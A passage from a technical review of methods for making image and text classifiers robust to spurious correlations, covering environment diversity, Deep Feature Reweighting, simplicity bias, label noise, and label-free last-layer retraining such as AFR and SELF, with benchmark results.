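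The proofs also cover a narrower setting than the experiments. They apply to choosing among features that are already separate, or to linear mixtures of features, not to deep networks. They also exclude core features that predict the label perfectly, as the bird in Waterbirds does apart from labelling errors. Adding a spurious feature to a perfect core feature incurs no penalty, whatever Z is.

### When the environments are known

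Even known environments may not be enough to identify the core feature, because several sets of features can look invariant when there are too few environments. In a simulation with two features in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), both the first feature alone and the two together were invariant across two environments. After a third environment was added, the first feature alone was still invariant, but the pair was not. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for avoiding such ties: leaving out a core feature or adding a spurious one must break the invariance, and a spurious feature must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing core one.

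*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses how different environments have to be for the core features to be identifiable. In its linear model, each environment e adds its own shift μ_e to the relation between the label and the spurious features. The parameter γ measures how much the average value of a spurious feature, for given core features, varies between environments. If μ_e is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data is enough to identify the core features.

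Shifts that differ in only one direction aren't enough either, because the other spurious directions would still look invariant. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the differences between the shifts span all d − k spurious dimensions, the core features are identifiable except in degenerate cases. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if there are d = 20 dimensions and k = 4 of them are core. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

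When the shifts are diverse enough in every direction, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |ℰ| is the number of environments. Below about half of this number, no estimator is reliably accurate. Multiplying by |ℰ| removes it from the formula, so the total amount of data depends on the diversity of the environments rather than on their number. Halving γ quadruples it.

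This helps explain why a split by a colour classifier's errors can work better than the supplied environments, because it gives the greatest possible diversity for colour. But which feature gets this diversity depends on which one the reference model uses. The analysis by Zhou and colleagues also takes the environments as given.

Their simulations agree with the theory. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features that a method selected correctly rose from 20% to 100%. The image experiments are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with no diversity to 84% with high diversity, but ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM was also 7 points ahead of ERM when the environments were identical, so differences between environments can't explain that advantage. On Waterbirds and CelebA, "high diversity" meant a weaker spurious correlation,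 which makes the task easier for any method.

Even when there is enough data to identify the core feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the core direction from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is hard. They motivate this assumption with known hardness results but don't derive it from them, and the constructed problems are worst cases. They also list structures that make fast recovery possible, such as core features whose correlation with the label stays stable across environments while the spurious features' correlation visibly changes.

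## What the network has already learned, and retraining its last layer on balanced data

A small held-out set with group labels also carries information that the training inputs and labels lack. It can be enough to correct a classifier that needs only a small correction. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is often the case. In their account, a network trained with ERM learns the core feature as well as the spurious one, but it fails on minority groups because its last layer gives the spurious feature too much weight.

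A ResNet-50 turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features or a representation, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class. If Kirichenko and colleagues are right, one can keep the expensive part of the network and fit only new weights for that sum. Whether this works depends on what it means for a network to have "learned" something:

- The core feature is present if the representation contains information about it in any form, however tangled.
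- It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the representation recovers it.
- It is used if changing it changes the network's output.

Retraining the last layer can put a decodable feature to use. It can't do much with information that only a non-linear function could extract.

### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation and trained a ResNet-50 on each. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

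| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the training data contained no waterbirds on land, training gave the network no incentive to rely on the bird rather than the background, and it did very badly on ordinary images. With the backgrounds removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey images. The pattern was the same when the networks had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. With a perfect correlation between the two, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

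The two features also seem to reach the last layer fairly separately. A network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the scores add up this way, reducing the background's contribution should leave the bird's intact.

Low worst-group accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network relies on a spurious correlation. The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey images, so it couldn't have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%, presumably because the unfamiliar backgrounds interfered with its predictions.

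All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, so they may have been able to tell birds apart before they were trained on Waterbirds. The networks in the Dominoes experiments started from random weights, which avoids this problem.

### Dominoes

The top half of a Dominoes image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to learn: a 7 or a 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, a ResNet-20, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

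When the match was perfect, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Blacking out the top half doesn't reliably test what such a network has learned, because the network may treat an empty square as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the representation, using validation data with groups of equal size, and measured how well it identified the bottom half.

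With a 95% or 99% match, it recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, even for cars and trucks. With a perfect match, it still did well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but not on MNIST-CIFAR.

A control experiment weakens the result for perfect correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the top digits, then fitted a new last layer to predict the bottom half, which the network had never seen. Accuracy was 92.5% for the 7s and 9s (MNIST-MNIST), 92.1% for the coats and dresses (MNIST-Fashion), and only 61.4% for the cars and trucks (MNIST-CIFAR). When the correlation was perfect, networks trained on both halves did no better than this on MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR. Training on both halves clearly taught the network something about the core feature only on MNIST-MNIST, where accuracy was about 99% compared with 92%. A new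 last layer can therefore decode a feature that the network never learned, especially when there are only two easy classes to separate.

Five-class Colored MNIST gave similar results, again without pretraining. When 95% of the images had the usual colour, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. When the correlation was 99.5%, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%, and when the correlation was perfect, from 0% to 77.3%.

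### How balanced data changes the weights

A classifier with two inputs shows why new data for the last layer can be enough. Suppose that the representation supplies a bird signal c and a background signal s, each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The bird signal is right for 90% of images, because the network sometimes misreads the bird, and the background signal is right for 95%. If the classes are equally common and the two signals err independently, the best logistic regression has the score

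$$\text{score}=\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\,c+\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,s=2.20\,c+2.94\,s$$

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. Whenever the signals disagree, the background wins. In group-balanced data, the background matches the label only half the time, so its weight becomes log(0.5/0.5), which is zero:

| | Fitted to training data | Fitted to balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the bird | 2.20 | 2.20 |
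| Weight on the background | 2.94 | 0 |
| Accuracy where the background matches | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy where it doesn't match | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy on the training mix | 95% | 90% |

The signals are the same in both columns. The original weights are the best possible ones for the training data, and average accuracy on such data falls when the background loses its weight. The example assumes that each signal has its own input, but a real network may mix the two in one feature.

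### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the training set, without group labels, and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Pass the held-out set through the network, save the representation of every example, and rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
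3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and drop examples of the other groups at random until all groups are equally large.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random subsets and average the weights.

For two classes coded as y = ±1, a balanced subset B and representations z_i, the fourth step minimises

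$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The penalty on absolute values, or ℓ1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because there are far more weights than examples. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced subset has only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where a single subset gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

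The only setting to tune is the penalty strength λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the last layer on half of the held-out set, choose the λ that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set. DFR therefore uses held-out group labels both to balance the groups and to choose λ. The next section covers variants that balance the data without group labels.

The first five rows of this table show worst-group accuracy, and the last two show average accuracy:

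| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR, last layer refitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| The same, minority groups kept from the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Average accuracy, ERM | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
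| Average accuracy, DFR | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 87.2% |

DFR exceeds group DRO or comes within about half a point of it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is 3 points behind. The Waterbirds comparison favours DFR because it fits its last layer to 133 images of waterbirds on land that group DRO uses only for tuning, while the training set has 56. When fitted to a balanced subset of the training data instead, DFR still reached 90.2%, so the extra images explain little of its gain over ERM.

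Refitting the last layer on training data worked much less well on CelebA and CivilComments. The network has already fitted those examples, and Kirichenko and colleagues show for Waterbirds that its representations of minority images it has trained on are distributed differently from those of new ones. A last layer fitted to the training representations then has to classify the new ones.

For the fifth row, they removed the minority groups from the first stage and used them only to train the last layer. The ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA, and retraining the last layer raised these figures to 89.9% and 89.0%. On CelebA, a network trained without any blond men in the first stage could therefore classify them well once its last layer was retrained. This is stronger evidence for the claim than the standard benchmark result, where the first stage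 includes some minority examples.

Retraining more than the last layer didn't help. Refitting the last two layers on balanced validation data gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as refitting only the last one. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training the whole network from scratch gave 35.6%. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear layer but not a deep network.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

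Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to a network trained on ImageNet itself, where nobody had added the spurious correlations on purpose. They used nine broad classes and images in which each object has a random background from another image. A last layer fitted to ordinary images correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones, so the representation contained more information about the objects than the classifier used.

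Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds reduced the share of predictions that matched the background's class from 14.8% to 11.2%. The share that stayed the same when only the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. The last layer therefore accounted for part of the reliance on backgrounds, but a good deal of it remained.

Texture was harder to correct. ImageNet networks tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict, and they followed shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which painting styles replace the original textures. This raised the share to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on both datasets together raised the share to 30.6% and kept accuracy at 74.5%. A network trained from scratch on the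 stylised images followed shape in 81.4% of cases, so refitting the last layer on those images achieved only about a fifth of the increase from full training.

### How much comes from pretraining

On the bird images, ImageNet pretraining could explain most of the result. Kirichenko and colleagues separated its effect from that of training on the target dataset. These are worst-group accuracies after DFR:

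| First stage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the target dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Target dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained network that had never trained on the dataset came within about 4 points of the full method, while a network trained only on Waterbirds learned too little for a new last layer to help much. The background-removal experiment therefore shows mainly that ERM doesn't destroy what the network learned about birds in pretraining. It is weaker evidence on whether ERM can learn the core feature when a strong spurious one is present. The poor result without pretraining doesn't settle that question either, because 4,795 images are few for training a deep network.

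CelebA provides better evidence. A network trained with ERM on 162,770 images, without pretraining, had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and DFR raised it to 85.0%. The network must have learned a good deal about hair colour from the biased data.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with many networks. One large network reached 94.0% on Waterbirds before training on it and 94.3% after. It had been pretrained on the bigger ImageNet-22k, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds bird types. The paper concludes that Waterbirds shouldn't be a primary measure of feature learning, which also limits what DFR's best-known result can prove.

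### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that networks can ignore every predictive feature except the simplest, which seems to contradict DFR's premise. They call this tendency extreme simplicity bias. In their synthetic data, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. The networks preferred the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

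To measure how much a network relies on a feature, Shah and colleagues replaced the feature's value in each example with its value from another example chosen at random. If performance doesn't change, the network doesn't use that feature. On images that paired a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, randomising the vehicle had no effect, while randomising the digit reduced performance to chance.

This test measures whether a network uses a feature, not whether the feature can be decoded. Shah and colleagues also studied only data in which the digit and vehicle matched perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that a network trained on such data relies on the digit alone. This was the only Dominoes case in which they couldn't decode the core feature well, and they could do so when even 1% of the training data were exceptions. The two groups therefore agree on the hardest case but disagree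 about how often real datasets resemble it.

Theoretical work partly supports the more pessimistic view. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, in a two-layer convolutional network, ERM learns the spurious feature quickly but leaves the network's representation of the core feature almost unchanged. If the network started from random weights, a retrained last layer would therefore have little information about the core feature to use. A pretrained network may already represent the core feature well, in which case leaving that representation almost unchanged does no harm.

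Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer, trained on linearly separable data, depends mainly on a single direction in its input, however many other useful features there are. They also report that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input. That result concerns what determines the output, and such a projection can still contain information about both bird and background.

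Even a decodable feature may be of little practical use if its signal is very faint. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports experiments in which the simple features grew so much faster than the others that a regression needed weights about 50 times as large as those of a regularised regression to use the others. DFR penalises large weights, so it could miss such a feature. DFR also rescales every feature to the same spread, which should help if the faint signal has a feature to itself, but not if it shares one with a much stronger signal.

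### Noisy labels

DFR's premise also depends on how reliably the core feature predicts the label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network in which each feature has its own noise. The core noise, with variance η²_core, is the part of the label that the core feature doesn't explain. The spurious noise, with variance η²_spu, is the part of the spurious feature that doesn't depend on the label. The weights that minimise the training loss give the core feature a share of

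$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α. The network thus learns a mixture of the two, in which the less noisy feature dominates.

Suppose the network has room for only one learned feature, so it must store this mixture as a single number. A new last layer can rescale the number but can't separate its parts. If the core signal has a variance of 1, the core noise 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.4, then α is 0.8. Once the correlation breaks, the spurious part is pure noise, but it makes up only 2.4% of the mixture's variance, and the best rescaling gives a squared error 1.24 times the minimum possible. With the two noise levels swapped, α is 0.2, the spurious part makes up 62% of the variance, and the error is 2.5 times the minimum.

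Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for wider linear networks. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, then after long training and a refit of the last layer, the error is at most

$$1+\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

times the minimum. If it is larger, the error can be far above the minimum. Waterbirds is a favourable case, since the bird determines the label apart from some labelling errors, while the background is wrong for 5% of the images.

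To test the theory, Ye and colleagues flipped labels at random and measured how much ERM training improved on the ImageNet starting point after refitting the last layer. On Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points, when the core feature was less noisy, to a loss of 12. On Waterbirds, training gained 1.8 points without flipped labels and lost 5.5 with 10% flipped. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the spurious noise, as the theory predicts. CelebA fits the theory less well, because training still helped slightly with 10% of labels flipped, although the spurious noise was only 6%.

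Freeze then Train, the method proposed by Ye and colleagues, compresses the pretrained representation with principal component analysis, without using the labels. It freezes the result as a quarter of the final features and trains the rest with ERM. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ERM followed by the same refit. Freezing all the features did slightly better, at 93.1%, which again suggests that on Waterbirds most of the accuracy comes from the pretrained representation. Ye and colleagues grouped the images by background only, so these figures aren't comparable with the usual ones.

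### Medical images and mixed features

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Almost half of the benign lesions in the training set have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. To obtain malignant examples with patches for validation and testing, Le and colleagues added patches to existing images. They found these accuracies:

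| | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy, in the usual sense of the lowest accuracy in any group, by 13 points to 77.7%. The group with the lowest accuracy after retraining is benign lesions without a patch. Le and colleagues report a gain of more than 21 points because they keep the name "worst group" for malignant lesions without a patch, which had the lowest accuracy under ERM.

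The patch also seems to have had little effect on the original network's errors. The network correctly classified 65.0% of malignant lesions with patches and 64.4% of those without. If it had relied on patches to predict that a lesion was benign, it should have missed many more of the malignant lesions with patches. The errors are more likely due to class imbalance, as only 12% of the training images are malignant. After retraining, the patch made a larger difference, and accuracy was higher with a patch in both classes. This may be because the patches on malignant lesions were added to the images, while those on benign lesions are real, so a new last layer could learn to tell the two kinds apart.

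Le and colleagues then examined the features the retrained networks used. DFR had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Maps of the image regions that activate each feature showed that some discarded features responded mainly to patches, while some of those kept responded only to lesions. Other features with large weights responded to a lesion when it was alone but to the patch instead when one was present. A linear layer can't separate two signals within one feature, so the classifier remained sensitive to patches. Le and colleagues caution that this result comes from one dataset and that activation maps can be inaccurate, but it fits the linear analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which mixed features limit a new last layer.

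### Features lost before the last layer

A network may also discard useful information before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore use features from every layer. They train a network with ERM, then fit a linear classifier to all its features on group-balanced data, with a penalty for using many of them. They keep only the features with the largest weights and fit a final classifier to those.

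| Worst-group accuracy | DFR | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The evidence for lost features is weak. The gain on HAM10000 is no larger than the variation between runs, and the result on CelebA is about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues' 88.3% with the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. The method did worse on Waterbirds, perhaps because there are so few balanced images for selecting features.

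### What determines the quality of the features

To test whether ERM's representation is the problem, Izmailov and colleagues compared it with those learned by methods that train the whole network for robustness. They applied DFR to each network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before DFR was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. With a new last layer, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust training methods they tested beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR.

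DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the held-out data came from later years than the training data. This suggests that group DRO works mainly by finding good weights for the last layer, and that its representation of the core feature is no better than ERM's.

Regularisation had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. Early stopping, which group DRO needs for good results, made little difference after refitting the last layer. Training didn't consistently strengthen the spurious feature, since on CelebA gender became harder to decode from many of the networks as they trained.

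The architecture and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, average accuracy on data like the training set predicted worst-group accuracy after DFR almost linearly. The best network reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, using only ERM and a new last layer. This relationship holds across architectures and kinds of pretraining, so it doesn't imply that training a given network for longer will improve its features.

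DFR often brought no improvement on the chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that ERM had already weighted the features well.

These results answer the objection that ERM learns especially poor features, but they don't show that its features are good enough for every task. All the methods compared could share the same weakness, and DFR measures only what a linear layer can extract. Izmailov and colleagues leave open whether any training method can produce substantially better features than ERM from the same starting network.

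## Retraining the last layer without group labels

DFR uses group labels to balance the held-out set and to choose one setting. A method can instead train a network with ERM as usual and then use a substitute for group labels on the held-out set alone. It doesn't have to find the groups in the whole training set, as JTT and EIIL try to do. As the substitute, Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) uses the network's confidence in the correct class, SELF uses disagreement between two versions of the network, GradTune uses the size of the gradient, and Evidential Alignment uses an estimate of uncertainty.

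### Held-out examples and fitted examples

JTT has to stop training its reference model early because a fully trained network makes almost no errors on its training data. Held-out data avoid this problem because a fully trained network still makes errors on new images, and these errors indicate where it relies on the background.

Held-out examples also have more influence on the new last layer than examples the network was trained on. With two classes, the derivative of the cross entropy with respect to the network's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A waterbird on land that the network has memorised might have p = 0.999, and one it has never seen might have p = 0.05, which makes the derivative 950 times as large for the unseen image.

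Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, measured how much this matters when the group labels are correct. Their method, CROIS, trains a network with ERM on one part of the data, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer with group DRO on a separate part. It needs group labels for the separate part, so it is a comparison for the label-free methods rather than one of them. These are its worst-group accuracies with 30% of the training set held out, next to a version that uses the same data in both stages:

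| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Last layer retrained on the same data | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Last layer retrained on separate data | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |

On the first three datasets, correct group labels helped much less when the network had already fitted the examples. On CivilComments, separate data made little difference.

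Group DRO also worked better on Waterbirds and CelebA when it changed only the last layer. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the whole network on the same held-out 30%, worst-group accuracy was 79.8% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.2% and 90.4% for the last layer alone in that set of runs. The choice of balancing method mattered most on text. On MultiNLI, group DRO on the last layer reached 78.0%, while dropping examples until the groups were equal in size gave 64.0%.

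### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the group labels with weights that depend on the network's own predictions. AFR has three steps:

1. Divide the training set at random, and train a network with ERM on 80% of it until it converges.
2. Run the network once on the other 20% and compute a fixed weight for each example.
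3. Retrain the last layer on this 20% with the weighted loss, starting from its original parameters.

The weight of example i is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma p_j)},\qquad \beta_y=\frac{1}{\text{number of held-out examples of class }y}$$

where p_i is the network's probability for the correct class and γ sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 weighs exp(4 × 0.90), or about 37 times, as much as one of the same class at p = 0.95. Unlike JTT's error set, the weights have no threshold, so an example that the network only just gets right also gains some weight.

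The formula would barely change the relative weights of examples that the network has fitted. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.99 gets only 4% more weight than one at p = 0.999, so only the class weights would matter. The same is true of any data when γ = 0, and Hill and colleagues point out that AFR then reduces to class-balanced retraining.

The objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the original last layer:

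$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\phi)+\lambda\,\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$$

Here φ is the last layer's new parameters and φ̂ is the parameters learned by ERM. The penalty keeps the classifier from fitting a few heavily weighted examples so closely that it loses accuracy on the majority groups.

Qiu and colleagues report each group's share of the total weight on Waterbirds at γ = 4.4. The table compares these shares with those in the data before weighting and with those under the class weights alone. The image counts are based on the assumption that the random 20% has the same mix of groups as the full training set.

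| Group | Held-out images | Share of images | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 700 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | about 37 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | about 11 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | about 211 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 31% |

At γ = 4.4, waterbirds make up 57% of the total weight on land backgrounds and 67% on water backgrounds. JTT's weights gave 56% and 67%, so the two methods weaken the shortcut by almost the same amount, although they compute their weights differently.

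But nearly a third of the weight is on about 11 images. With these group shares, a standard measure of effective sample size, 1/Σμ_i², cannot exceed about 100, although there are 959 images. That would be too few to train a deep network, but it can be enough to adjust a linear layer that has a reasonable starting point.

AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. JTT did better only on CivilComments, by 0.6 points, but AFR's lead on CelebA and MultiNLI was less than 1 point. AFR lost less average accuracy than JTT on the first three datasets. On CelebA, for example, its average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with JTT's 88.0%. AFR took 6% longer to train than ERM on average, while JTT took 205% longer.

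Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on chest X-rays from two collections, with the source of the image as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 4.4% with ERM, 56.0% with AFR and 59.8% with DFR. However, the paper's group counts show pneumonia in 9.5% of the images from one source and 8.9% of those from the other. If those counts are right, the source hardly predicts the label, and class imbalance is a more likely cause of ERM's low accuracy.

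AFR lowered accuracy only slightly where no spurious feature was known. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of everyday object, AFR's accuracy on the worst class was 89.3%, compared with 89.6% for ERM.

#### Choosing γ

The penalty and early stopping contribute little to AFR's results on the image datasets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it fell from 73.4% to 71.1%. The exact weighting function also seems unimportant, since two others that decrease with p gave 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds.

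The value of γ matters more. When Qiu and colleagues ran AFR for a fixed 100 steps without the penalty, they found these worst-group accuracies:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.3% | 76.2% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 75.9% | 81.1% | 72.1% | 61.0% | 47.2% |

Most values of γ beat ERM, but the best value on one dataset is a poor choice on the other. The main experiments used validation data with group labels to choose both the settings and the stopping time. The range of γ searched also differed between datasets, from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, 1 to 3 on CelebA, and 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI. Someone with a new dataset would not know which range to search. About five group-labelled validation images were enough to tune AFR on Waterbirds, but this may not carry over to datasets where the right range is unknown or where the choice of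 γ matters more. On Waterbirds, γ = 4 and γ = 8 work almost equally well.

#### Why the weights cannot balance CelebA

AFR scores well below DFR's 88.3% on CelebA. An example's weight depends only on its class and p, so two blond people with the same p get the same weight. Blond men can therefore make up half of the blond class's weight only if they are at least as numerous as blond women at some value of p. The training set has 16 times as many blond women as blond men, and some of those women are still hard to classify for a network that relies on gender.

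Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better weighting formula could solve this. They trained a small neural network to turn the class labels and first-stage predictions into weights that balance the groups as well as possible, but it could not balance them on CelebA. The function it learned was close to an exponential that falls with p, as in AFR. Retraining the last layer on the same held-out data with weights computed from true group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of about 86%. AFR's 4-point shortfall therefore seems to come from the limited information in the predictions rather than from how AFR uses it.

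### GradTune

*GradTune* (2025) fine-tunes the last layer on held-out examples with large gradient norms. An example's gradient norm measures how strongly it would change the network's parameters in one training step. In preliminary experiments, minority examples in the held-out set had larger norms. The method uses no group labels for training or validation, and the paper reports competitive results on four standard benchmarks.

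The signal may be close to AFR's. For the weights of the last layer, with two classes and a representation z, the norm of the gradient is

$$\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,\lVert z\rVert$$

so if GradTune measures the gradient there, it ranks examples by the same error 1 − p, multiplied by the length of the representation. The two methods would then select different examples only where that length varies a good deal. An example with a wrong label would also have a large gradient.

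### SELF and disagreement between models

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, use a signal that doesn't require the labels of the held-out examples in advance. Their method is selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It compares the outputs of two models, f and g, on a held-out set X and keeps the n examples with the highest total cost:

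$$D=\arg\max_{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}\;\sum_{x\in S}c\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

In the main version, f is the final ERM network, g is a copy saved earlier in training, and c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An annotator then labels the selected examples with their classes. SELF fine-tunes the last layer on these examples, drawing equally from each class. It starts from the ERM weights because the selected set is so small. Another version creates g by switching off random units in the last layer. Two others replace g with the true labels and select the examples with the highest loss, one using the final model and the other using the early-stopped model.

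A small example shows why disagreement between two models can point to minority groups. Suppose one model gives the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1, and the other reverses the weights. For a waterbird on water, both signals are +1 and both models give a score of 3. For a waterbird on land, the background signal is −1, so the scores are 1 and −1, and the models disagree about the class. They disagree regardless of which one relies more on the background.

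LaBonte and colleagues prove this more generally. For a minority and a majority example whose features have equal strength, the models disagree more on the minority example, by an amount proportional to the difference between their weights on the spurious feature. The proof assumes that both models have the same features and the same total weight across core and spurious features. If both models rely equally on the background, there is no disagreement to use.

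#### How many labels SELF needs

LaBonte and colleagues tried selections of 20, 100 and 500 examples and say they need less than 3% of the held-out class labels. This is true for the four datasets combined, where selecting 500 examples from each uses 2.7% of the 74,355 held-out examples, but not for Waterbirds alone, where even 20 labels are 3.3% of the 600 held-out images. On MultiNLI, 500 labels are 1.2% of the held-out set.

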